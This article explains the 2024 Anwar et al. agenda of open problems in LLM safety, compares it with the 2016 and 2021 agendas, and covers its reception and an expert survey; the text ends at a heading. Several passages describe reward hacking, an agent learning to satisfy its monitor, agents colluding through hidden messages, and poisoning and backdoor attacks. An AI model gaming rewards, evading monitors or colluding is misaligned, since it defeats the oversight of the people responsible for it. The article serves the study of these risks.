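# Reception of the Anwar et al. LLM safety agenda and its comparison with other safety research agendas

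## What the 2024 agenda says and why its authors wrote it

In April 2024 Usman Anwar, then a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, published a research agenda for AI safety with his supervisor, David Krueger, and a large group of co-authors. A research agenda selects problems and argues that other researchers should work on them, in this case problems in keeping AI systems from causing harm. Theirs is much longer than two earlier agendas in the field, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

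*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 challenges and 214 numbered research questions about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its main text is about 100 pages long. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions.

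### Publication

The authors posted the agenda on the preprint server arXiv on 15 April 2024. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal, accepted a revised version on 2 September and published it on 17 September, according to the University of Oxford's repository record. The list of authors grew from 38 on the agenda's project website to 42 in the journal's daily digest of 3 September (TMLR, 2024). The published text also includes a question that the website lacks, about how far one fixed model can carry out any function given the right prompt.

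The same digest announced two certifications for the paper. The Expert Certification goes to papers whose authors include highly rated TMLR reviewers, according to TMLR's guidelines for reviewers, so it honours the authors more than the text. The Survey Certification marks a survey that exceeds the criteria for acceptance. Neither certification establishes whether the authors picked the right problems, and acceptance doesn't either, since the journal, by its own description, "emphasizes technical correctness over subjective significance".

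### Alignment, safety and assurance

Authors use the three main words of the title differently, so Anwar and colleagues define them at the start. Following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, they call a system *aligned* when it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends, and they specify that this actor is the LLM's developer, not its user. An aligned system can still go wrong, for instance because it lacks the ability to do what the developer wants.

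A system is *safe* to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. Safety depends on how people deploy and use the system as well as on its technical properties. The authors set no criteria for what counts as harm. Alignment often helps with safety, but a developer with bad aims could use alignment methods to make a system more dangerous.

*Assurance* is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. The evidence may come from scientific understanding, tests of behaviour, explanations of what happens inside the model, or the developer's adherence to responsible practices. Assurance is central to much of the agenda because a model could be safe without anyone being able to show it, and the authors want researchers to be able to. They compare LLMs with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, where engineers rely on an understanding of the physics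 as well as on tests, and they doubt that tests alone will be enough for LLMs.

The definitions fit the agenda's central topics better than its peripheral ones, so the list of challenges is a better guide to its scope. The authors say that their notion of safety excludes intentional harm, yet one of the 18 challenges is misuse, which they discuss mainly in terms of people who mean to do damage, such as propagandists and hackers. Because the exclusion is explicit, a fraud can't be brought under the definition as harm "unplanned" by the developer. Two of the technical challenges, on jailbreaks and on poisoned training data, also assume an attacker. The authors depart from their definition of alignment too. When they discuss values, they drop the assumption that the developer's intent is what matters and ask whose values an LLM should follow.

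### The selection rule

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge "foundational" if it would be highly difficult to assure the safety and alignment of LLMs, and of systems built on them, without overcoming it. They prioritized foundational challenges that are unambiguous (by which they mean "not speculative"), "prime for research", and highly relevant to the harms and risks of current and forthcoming LLMs.

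The word "forthcoming" allows the agenda to include LLM-agents, which are LLMs with the tools and autonomy to act over many steps. The authors expected these agents to multiply the risks of existing models. The bar against speculative challenges became the most disputed part of the rule, as discussed in a later section. The first test, "highly difficult", is a softer standard than "impossible", and the authors give no survey or scoring scheme behind their choices. Those choices reflect the judgement of a large group of specialists, and another group could apply the same rule and arrive at a somewhat different list.

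### The eighteen challenges

The authors sort the challenges into three groups. The table paraphrases each challenge as they saw it in 2024.

| Group | Challenge | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | In-context learning | Researchers do not know well how a model picks up a new task from its prompt |
| | Capabilities | "Capability" has no agreed meaning, and tests misjudge it |
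| | Effects of scale | Nobody can reliably predict what larger models will be able to do |
| | Reasoning | The origin and limits of reasoning in LLMs are unclear |
| | LLM-agents | Models that pursue goals may deceive, seek power or escape monitoring |
| | Multi-agent safety | Agents that are safe alone may fail together or collude |
| | Safety and performance | Researchers cannot say which trade-offs between the two are unavoidable |
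| Development and deployment | Pretraining | Models absorb harmful material from internet text |
| | Finetuning | Further training may hide unwanted abilities without removing them |
| | Evaluation | Prompt wording, leaked test items and biased judges distort results |
| | Interpretability | Explanations of a model may not match its inner workings |
| | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Crafted inputs get past safeguards |
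| | Poisoning and backdoors | Attackers may plant hidden behaviour through training data |
| Sociotechnical | Values | It is unclear which values, and whose, an LLM should follow |
| | Misuse | The same abilities serve harmless and malicious ends |
| | Trustworthiness | Bias, uneven performance and overreliance can hurt users |
| | Socioeconomic impact | Automation may cost jobs and widen inequality |
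| | Governance | Institutions, technical tools and concrete proposals are lacking |

Anwar et al. call 13 of the 18 challenges fully technical and describe technical problems as their main focus. But the five sociotechnical challenges have 83 numbered questions, more than either of the two groups of technical challenges, which have 68 and 63. Governance accounts for 34 of the 83.

Capabilities are one example from the first group. A model that fails a test for a dangerous skill may lack the skill, may have misinterpreted the task, or may have the skill but not show it because safety training suppresses it. In the last case, a little more training or a clever prompt could bring the skill back. An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an average score, cannot distinguish these cases. Intuitions about people do not help much either. OpenAI's GPT-4 did markedly worse on a counting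 task when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, a pattern few people who can count would show.

Anwar et al. want a way to defend claims that a capability is absent from a model, partly present or robustly present. They sketch several definitions that might support such claims. A capability could be defined as reliable performance over a stated range of inputs, as a particular computation inside the network, or as a statistical factor that explains why some models score higher than others, much as psychologists analyse tests of human ability. They do not choose among these definitions, and they say that the merits of each are not well understood.

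Data poisoning, in the second group, shows how an open problem becomes a research question. An attacker poisons a model by planting text in its training data so that the model later misbehaves, often only when its input contains a particular trigger. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The risk is plausible because developers gather training text from web pages that outsiders can edit. Researchers had already shown that an attacker with 60 dollars could poison the data of large image models by editing public web content. Nobody had shown the same for LLM pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and Anwar and colleagues attribute this largely to cost. They estimate that pretraining the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models would cost an outsider about 300,000 dollars, and the largest more than 2.5 million.

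The authors therefore pose question 126, which begins, "Can we devise finetuning strategies that can serve as a proxy for pretraining". They suggest taking a model whose developers have released its training data and several intermediate versions, and continuing its training with some poisoned text mixed in. An experimenter could then measure how much poisoned text an attack needs and whether it works better early or late in training. The experimenter could also check whether the backdoor unlocks one narrow behaviour or any behaviour the attacker likes, since the second is far more worrying.

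The third group holds problems that call mainly for expertise from outside AI, for example from law, economics or sociology. On values, Anwar et al. start from the common formula that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest. They suspect that a "technical lottery" affects which values developers build in, and that developers may favor the values that are easiest to measure, regardless of which ones people most want. Their example is honesty, which is harder to evaluate than helpfulness or harmlessness. They write that developers have mostly trained for the other two. In Question 132, they ask what justifies choosing one set of values over another.

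### The case for a new agenda

Anwar and colleagues' first reason for writing the agenda is that LLMs differ from the systems earlier agendas addressed. An LLM can take on a new task from a few lines of ordinary language, so no fixed list of tests covers everything it may do. It also has no robust way of ranking its inputs by authority, so it may follow an instruction planted in a web page instead of the developer's. When many products use the same model, a single flaw may make them all fail at once. Anwar and colleagues argue that earlier lists of problems, including those of 2016 and 2021, leave out many challenges of this kind. They acknowledge that "Alignment of Language Agents" (2021), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, focuses exclusively on LLMs, but find it narrow because it deals with accidental mistakes in specifying a system's objective.

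The claim of novelty fits some of the listed challenges better than others. In-context learning and prompt injection depend on how LLMs work, but backdoors are an older problem, and Anwar et al. draw on earlier research about backdoors in image classifiers. One established defense generates many possible triggers and checks whether an attacker has planted any of them. Anwar et al. doubt that it will carry over to LLMs because the space of possible inputs is so large. For much of the list, then, they argue that known problems have returned in a form that old techniques do not handle. This claim is more modest than saying the problems are wholly new, but it is still a reason to write a new agenda.

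Their second reason concerns who sets the direction of research. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading LLM developers, had both published accounts of their approach to safety. Anwar et al. object that these agendas lack diversity and concentrate on directions that each company already champions. A student who relied on them would learn what the company plans to do, which may leave out problems that it has no plan for or no commercial interest in. Anwar et al. contrast this with their own range of affiliations, which are nearly all universities and include no commercial LLM developer. But academics have leanings too, and a rule that favours problems "prime for research" will tend to favour problems that they can publish on.

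The third reason is that, after the success of LLMs, many academics came to feel that important work in machine learning required resources that only companies had. Anwar and colleagues describe their agenda as partly a rebuttal of that view, and argue that alignment and safety are ripe for academic contributions. Question 126 supports them, since its purpose is to replace an unaffordable experiment with an affordable one. Other questions are harder to pursue on a small budget. Question 76 is about "task-blocking" models, which developers would pretrain to strongly resist learning specific harmful tasks. A realistic test of these models could incur the pretraining costs that Anwar and colleagues calculate elsewhere. They also acknowledge that companies offer the most capable models only as an online service, which limits how closely outsiders can examine them.

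### Readers and the size of the questions

The authors describe the agenda as "a call to action for machine learning researchers" and aim it especially at people early in their careers. They assume the knowledge of a first-year graduate student in machine learning or natural language processing. Announcing the agenda on a forum for alignment researchers, Krueger and Anwar describe their intended reader as a first-year PhD student who is new to LLM safety. Anwar, who conceived and led the project, was a second-year PhD student at the time. The authors also hope to attract people who have no prior concern with safety and simply want interesting problems about LLMs.

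This readership explains the format. Each of the 18 challenges stands on its own, with background and related work before the questions, so a student can read one and skip the rest. The authors meant each question to be roughly big enough for a dissertation. A question of that size gives a new doctoral student a place to begin and several years of work. An instruction to make AI safe is too broad to offer much of a starting point, and a single experiment would be finished within months.

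The questions vary in size more than that aim suggests. Question 128, on whether scale makes a model easier to poison, looks about right for a doctoral thesis, because early experiments conflict and a student could repeat them at each stage of training. Question 132, on what justifies a choice of values, seems too large for one, since moral philosophers have long worked on it.

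## How Concrete Problems and Unsolved Problems chose what to study

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

In the mid-2010s, public discussion of AI accidents focused on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly specified goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that such cases were unnecessary for taking accidents seriously and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people give a machine-learning system the wrong objective, are not careful enough about how it learns, or make other mistakes in building it. They looked for such problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems.

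Concrete Problems discusses supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and above all reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. It predicts that the danger will grow as agents take direct control of things like industrial processes, and says that systems that only output a recommendation to a person have fairly limited potential to cause harm. It mentions language models only in passing, as systems that might output offensive text.

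Concrete Problems uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. Two of its five problems arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Scalable oversight is the problem of a designer who could judge the robot's work correctly but lacks the resources to do so often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put lost phones aside, but it can't ask the staff about every object. The other two problems concern learning. A robot that experiments with ways of mopping should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use).

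Concrete Problems treated a problem as "ready for experimentation" even if it was not close to being solved. For example, a designer could penalize a robot for any difference between a room's current state and its starting state, but the robot would then resist every change, including changes made by other people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but a robot carrying a heavy box might cause damage by suddenly stopping. Concrete Problems did not settle on the right baseline, but it proposed a first experiment in which an agent has to move a block in a simulated room full of vases. Rearranging the vases each time would test whether the agent learns to avoid them without an explicit instruction.

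Because *Concrete Problems* focused on accidents, it only listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy as related topics in a short section near the end, though it supported research on them.

### Five years of hindsight

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt offered a revised and expanded collection of problems, drawing on "five years of hindsight". Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 agenda. The four broadened the scope beyond accidents, defining ML safety as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. They chose problems that more capable systems could be expected to make worse, or that seemed likely to become harder within the decade.

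Unsolved Problems draws much of its argument from older branches of engineering. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Boeing made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. Unsolved Problems concludes that safety research should run ahead of the systems that will need it, though it too favors directions that researchers could start on within a few years.

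*Unsolved Problems* sorts twelve problems into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attackers and rare events, such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems erased a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. Monitoring includes spotting anomalies, getting models to report their uncertainty accurately and finding functions hidden inside them. Alignment concerns objectives, which are hard to specify, hard to pursue and easy to game. Systemic safety means using machine learning to make a model's surroundings safer, for instance by finding flaws in software or giving political leaders better forecasts.

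One of the new problems came directly from large pretrained models. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although they had not explicitly trained it to. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that developers might release a model without knowing what it can do. They wanted large research groups to scan models for hazardous abilities, and they suggested planting known functions in a model to test whether the scanning methods find them. Anwar et al. raise a similar concern in their 2024 challenges on capabilities and scale.

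An appendix to Unsolved Problems rates each of its twelve problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability, which Anwar and colleagues did not do for theirs. Unintended consequences, the successor to side effects, has the highest rating for neglectedness and the lowest for tractability, so Unsolved Problems did not expect a large research effort to be very fruitful yet. Concrete Problems had treated the same problem as ready for experiment in 2016. The two judgements are compatible, since the experiment with the vases could be easy to run and still help researchers little in solving the problem in a real office.

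### The three agendas compared

| | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Anwar and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System assumed | RL agents and supervised learners | Machine-learning systems in general, including large pretrained models and future agents | LLMs and LLM-agents |
| Selection rule | Accident risks that researchers can test now and that matter for leading systems | Problems that grow with capability or will get harder within the decade | Obstacles to assurance that are not speculative, are ready for research and matter for current or forthcoming LLMs |
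| Number of problems | 5 | 12, in 4 areas | 18, with 214 questions |
| Misuse and society | Related topics, outside the scope | Misuse under monitoring; society mainly through technical tools | Five sociotechnical challenges, including misuse and governance |
| Intended reader | Machine-learning researchers, to judge by the proposed experiments | Technical machine-learning researchers | Machine-learning and language researchers, especially newcomers; other specialists for the sociotechnical part |

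Concrete Problems (2016) and the Anwar et al. agenda (2024) both tell researchers to avoid speculation and work on what they can study now. Unsolved Problems (2021) is less strict. Hendrycks and colleagues openly called their proposal for improving governance decisions speculative, and they discussed future agents that might hide their behaviour from monitors. Because the 2016 and 2024 selection rules are similar, much of the difference between those two lists comes from the systems that researchers could study at the time. But the inclusion of misuse and society in 2024 is a change of principle, because Amodei and colleagues knew of those topics in 2016 and set them aside.

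### Where the five problems of 2016 went

The problem of side effects has changed least. In 2021, Unsolved Problems suggested remedies such as agents that prefer reversible actions and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues discuss the problem under LLM-agents, where it comes from a user's incomplete request instead of a designer's incomplete reward, since users may not list everything the agent should leave as it is. They cite tests in which LLM-agents filled such gaps with unwarranted assumptions and took risky actions. LLM-agents can also ask users what they meant, but Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear how well this would work in unfamiliar situations.

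Unsolved Problems discussed reward hacking in 2021 under the name "proxy gaming". Its example is an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that if the reward is itself a neural network, an agent has an incentive to look for the network's errors much as an attacker would, so defences against attackers matter here too. The 2024 agenda has no separate heading for reward hacking but covers it in two discussions of LLM-agents. One is about agents that go on learning after release and may pick up misaligned goals. The other is about oversight, where an agent that obtains information about its monitor may learn to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving well.

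Unsolved Problems (2021) had no heading for scalable oversight either. Its nearest idea was to build systems that check statements people can't verify in a reasonable time. Scalable oversight returned in 2024 as part of evaluation, but the main difficulty had changed. In Concrete Problems (2016), a person could judge the robot's work by looking at it for a few hours, but time was scarce. Anwar and colleagues worry about models whose work people can't reliably judge at all. They list several proposed solutions, including debate between AI systems, and object that important technical details are often missing. They also doubt that most real tasks divide cleanly into parts that are easier to check, which most of the proposals rely on.

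Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems in 2016, yet neither later agenda has a heading for it. Hendrycks and colleagues touch on it in 2021 when they cite a safe exploration benchmark in support of teaching systems to obey constraints. The closest match in the 2024 agenda is a discussion of the tools that developers give LLM-agents, such as web access, and of how to test agents in an isolated environment first. A likely reason for the decline is that an LLM learns most of what it knows from stored text and can't cause damage while doing so. This applies less to agents that keep learning while they work, so the problem could well return.

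Distributional shift is harder to trace because it has split into two topics. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well in new conditions and to detect when it was performing badly. In 2021, Unsolved Problems put the first aim under robustness and the second mostly under monitoring, which includes calibration, meaning that when a model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. The nearest heading in Anwar et al. (2024) is about finetuning, the further training that developers use to make a model safe. Finetuning in English carries over to many other languages, but it can fail for languages with little training text, or for text in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That heading covers only the first aim, and the need for a model to detect its own limits comes up separately, in advice about LLM-agents.

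### What was new in 2024, and what went missing

In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, has no counterpart in the earlier lists. Anwar and colleagues report a proof that a fairly small model with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If this were true of real models, it might be impossible to train one to resist every jailbreak. But the proof relies on hand-crafted weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it is unclear how far it applies to actual LLMs.

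Prompt injection is also new, as are most of the risks from groups of LLM-agents. In Concrete Problems (2016), the other agents were mainly people whose interests the robot should not harm. By 2024, the concern had extended to what AI agents do to and with each other. For instance, agents may collude by hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and Anwar and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did this despite instructions not to.

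In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called policy work integral to safe deployment but kept to machine-learning research because they expected technical readers. The 2024 agenda discusses governance in more detail, including licences for developers, control over computing power and the ownership of data that LLMs create.

Other topics shrank or disappeared between 2021 and 2024. None of the 18 challenges is devoted to anomaly detection, rare extreme events or forecasting tools for leaders. Machine learning for cyber defence appears as a suggestion in the discussion of misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted systems that reason about ethics at an expert level, perhaps starting with problems from the philosophy olympiad. Anwar and colleagues still ask which values a model should have, but they look to philosophers and moral psychologists to help answer this.

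Some of these omissions follow from the decision to write only about LLMs. Anwar and colleagues do not cover vision models, recommender systems or embodied learning agents, so the cleaning robot from Concrete Problems would fall outside their agenda unless an LLM controlled it. An LLM could do forecasting, so the omission of that topic may instead follow from the selection rule, since better forecasts would help the institutions around a model without providing evidence that the model is safe.

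Anwar and colleagues call "Alignment of Language Agents", the 2021 agenda on LLMs by Kenton and colleagues, perhaps the closest work to their own in scope. It covers what "Concrete Problems" treated as cases where the designer has specified the wrong goal, and leaves out attackers, collusion between agents and governance. The 2024 agenda combined the focus on LLMs that Kenton and colleagues had already adopted with the wider range of problems that Hendrycks and colleagues had already covered in "Unsolved Problems".

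### Three of the 2016 problems against real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. Despite its date, this short workshop paper draws on sources from 2020 and earlier, so it is not a response to chatbots.

For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida in 2016 after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Press reports concentrated on what the software had failed to recognize, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also examined how people supervised the cars. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did, and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case it named the driver's overreliance on automation among the key causes,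 and found that the car's system for monitoring the driver's attention did not work well. Both cars had the sort of safety mechanism that researchers propose, but people did not use it as its designers assumed.

Raji and Dobbe's main case for side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private records and led to a lawsuit. They argue that a company may gain from such harm and knowingly accept it, so the harm is not always a well-meaning designer's oversight. They also point to harms that occur before a system does anything, such as the exploitation of badly paid workers who label its training data.

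Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a strikingly effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The project closed before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

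The cases fit the 2016 definitions loosely. Safe exploration concerns actions an agent takes in order to learn, whereas a car that can't see a lorry looks more like distributional shift, as does Watson's failure to keep up with a new drug. Amodei and colleagues had also said that privacy was outside their scope. But Raji and Dobbe's main point still holds, at least for the crashes, because it rests on official investigators' findings. They conclude that the taxonomy misses ordinary engineering errors, that researchers should derive safety problems from real cases as well as from theory, and that safety requirements should not be left to a small group of developers. A handful of selected cases can't show how common such failures are.

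The 2024 agenda does the most to address the last of these complaints. It has a heading on overreliance and questions about corporate power and the rights of data workers, and Anwar and colleagues insist that every LLM is a sociotechnical system. They also concede that covering these matters in a separate part understates how closely social and technical problems are connected. The Uber crash is an example of that connection, since a technical means of oversight existed but the managers neglected it.

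The agenda draws less on real cases. Anwar and colleagues mention some incidents, such as a mental health charity that tried LLM-based therapy on its users without their informed consent, and they recommend case studies of early deployments. But they derive their problems mostly from research papers. They give engineering practice the least attention of the three. They ask how developers can show that a system is still safe after an update, and they want standards for how companies make decisions internally, but none of the 18 challenges is about mistakes in building and maintaining a system.

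## How researchers received, cited and used the agenda

### The authors' appeal to alignment researchers

In June 2024 Krueger and Anwar announced the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. They wrote the post without their co-authors and warned that the co-authors might not share its views. Krueger and Anwar complained that safety researchers who work on LLMs, especially junior ones, cluster around a few topics, such as scalable oversight, jailbreaking and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers). They argued that the field should pursue a wider range of research because nobody knows in advance which research will succeed.

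They also thought the forum was too optimistic about interpretability. Researchers often have no reliable way to check whether an explanation of a model's inner workings is correct, and such checks may be impossible to scale. AI systems may also lack human concepts or have only distorted versions of them, in which case even the best imaginable tools might not make a system understandable.

Krueger and Anwar also criticized evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Many proposals for governing AI depend on these tests, but Krueger and Anwar saw no mature science of evaluation to support them, and noted that evaluators had yet to adopt lessons from systems engineering. In a footnote, they attributed some of the enthusiasm for evaluations to "background pessimism" among safety researchers.

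The post recommended some problems over others, which the agenda does not do. Krueger and Anwar called data poisoning highly neglected and as alarming as jailbreaking. They said the same of removing harmful abilities that developers don't know a model has. They also wanted more work on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and on "task-blocking" models that resist learning harmful tasks.

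They asked the forum for comments, which they said could inform their research, but got little response. Anwar's online talk for the discussion group BuzzRobot, *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging?*, also had a small audience of 38 people.

### An objection to "trade-offs"

The main comment on the forum post was about the agenda's challenge on the trade-off between safety and performance, which Krueger and Anwar consider central to the risk of catastrophe. They expect this trade-off to persist, which makes it harder for competing developers to agree on precautions. For example, an AI that works only as a tool may be much safer than an agent with its own goals, but agents are likely to outcompete it.

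The commenter preferred "safety/performance trade-offs" to the older "alignment tax", but thought that both would mislead people. "Tax" suggests that developers can simply pay it. On hearing "trade-offs", many people will conclude that researchers already know how to make systems safe if developers give up enough performance. They may also assume that this sacrifice puts no hard limit on what a system can do. The commenter wanted a phrase closer to a trade-off between performance and the *lower bound* on risk.

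A trade-off means that the lowest risk anyone knows how to achieve rises with performance. That risk could still be high at every level of performance, including the level that makes a system worth using.

Krueger and Anwar themselves write in the same post that nobody can provide high levels of assurance for the most advanced systems, and that this will probably remain true indefinitely. In the agenda, Anwar and colleagues leave open which trade-offs are unavoidable in making LLMs safe.

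This only partly answers the objection. The commenter had granted that the mistaken conclusion does not follow logically from the phrase, and that it is harmless for near-term work on LLMs, but worried about people in governance who won't read the papers that contain the caveats. The commenter gave no evidence that such people misunderstand the phrase, though the concern is reasonable for a label that is easy to repeat.

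### Citations and shared authors

Citation totals favour older papers. The 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar by August 2025 at the latest, according to a blog post about it, or about 400 a year. At that rate, Unsolved Problems would have had roughly 1,600 by then, and the 2024 agenda, then 16 months old, a little over 500. A much lower total for the 2024 agenda would therefore not show that researchers were ignoring it. The field has also grown since 2016, so a paper can now gather citations faster.

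Citations also differ in what they show about use. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries had discussed at a conference. Their paper, *Singapore Consensus*, cites the agenda twice, once to support a remark that training data is hard to filter because there is so much of it in so many languages. They could have cited another paper for that remark without changing the rest of the paper.

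In the other citation, the researchers credit the agenda as one of 13 research frameworks they synthesized, together with the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. This claim of use is stronger but vague, because they name all 13 in a single sentence and do not say what they took from each.

Several of the 2024 agenda's co-authors also worked on these documents. Bengio and Tegan Maharaj helped plan the *Singapore Consensus*, Stephen Casper coordinated the writing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed. Bengio, Casper and Yejin Choi are among the first seven authors of the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

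The overlap continued the following year with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. Bengio and Maharaj sat on its steering committee, and Alan Chan, another co-author of the agenda, contributed. When these documents cover the same topics as the agenda, shared authorship may explain the similarity as well as any influence of the agenda would.

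### A survey built on the agenda

The clearest case of use is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It aimed to tell funders and policymakers which technical research would reduce AI risks most for the money. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues based their first list of research areas for experts to rate particularly on the 2024 agenda, which they chose for its structured overview of technical problems in LLM safety. They also drew on *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) and a market report on AI assurance. After about 15 experts had suggested changes, the list had 105 areas in 20 categories.

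The survey was not fully independent of the agenda's authors. O'Brien and colleagues thank Anwar, Krueger and their co-author Peter Hase for feedback. They recruited mainly by inviting the first authors of papers they had chosen as examples of each area, and those first authors include Casper and Chan. Respondents were anonymous, so it is unclear how many of the agenda's authors took part.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 answered, or about 10%. Each respondent picked categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5, according to how far they agreed with two statements:

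- *Importance:* solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability:* an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. The respondents made 546 assessments, only about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either scale and ranked the other 76. The table shows the top ten, with the number of ratings in brackets and the challenge in the 2024 agenda that seems closest to each area.

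| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Closest challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | Effects of scale |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | Misuse, evaluation |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | LLM-agents, evaluation |
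| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | LLM-agents |
| 5 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | Misuse, evaluation |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | Capabilities, finetuning |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 | Multi-agent safety |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 | Multi-agent safety |
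| 9 | Measuring cyber threats from advanced abilities | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 | Misuse |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 | Values |

All six areas on interactions between agents ranked in the top 18 in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which supports the agenda's decision to make multi-agent safety a separate challenge. But no more than seven people rated any of the six. These raters had chosen the category themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether experts favoured their own fields.

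General theories of how neural networks learn ranked lowest. Research on how training finds a network with few errors came last, with a score of 4.67. The definition of tractability probably contributed, since few theories are likely to produce results within two years, but respondents also rated these areas low on importance. They gave higher ratings to theory that concerns LLMs directly. Research on how LLMs reason, and where their reasoning fails, came twelfth, with a perfect 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability.

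### How the experts compared with the authors

The ranking partly supports Krueger and Anwar's complaint about clustering. Debate between AI systems, a well-known approach to scalable oversight, came 32nd. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections came 51st, and the analysis of features and circuits, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, came 60th. Research on whether interpretability methods work came 13th, which closely matches the forum post. The tractability question was about *extra* money, so respondents may have marked down areas that already had many researchers.

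But they did not share the authors' enthusiasm for the problems the post had called neglected. Defences against poisoning and backdoors ranked 36th, and an area that includes tracing behaviour to training data ranked 38th. Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks, the closest match to task-blocking, ranked 62nd, with a tractability score of only 2.80. Techniques for changing specific behaviours, including the removal of unknown harmful abilities, ranked 67th. A problem can be neglected because it is hard. Each of these areas also received only four or five ratings.

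The respondents were also keen on evaluations. O'Brien and colleagues counted six of the top ten areas as focused on better tests for dangerous capabilities. One respondent wrote that anything bringing "clarity and focus to the science of evaluations" would be enormously helpful. Krueger and Anwar doubted that current tests were good enough to base policy on, but the two views can be consistent, since a small grant may achieve more where methods are immature.

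The second-place ranking of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests can be read similarly. Krueger and Anwar had written that the evidence for terrorists using LLMs to build weapons of mass destruction was very limited, and that relying on it threatened the credibility of people who warn about AI catastrophe. Better tests would provide some of the missing evidence, whether it supported or weakened the concern.

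The survey reduced safety/performance trade-offs more than any other topic from the agenda. Anwar and colleagues had made them one of their 18 challenges, but the survey only mentions "characterizing safety-performance trade-offs" in its description of a broader area, evaluation methods. The description doesn't warn that high assurance may be unavailable. The forum commenter had worried about this sort of thing, and the survey's readers were funders and policymakers.

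### What the survey could not test

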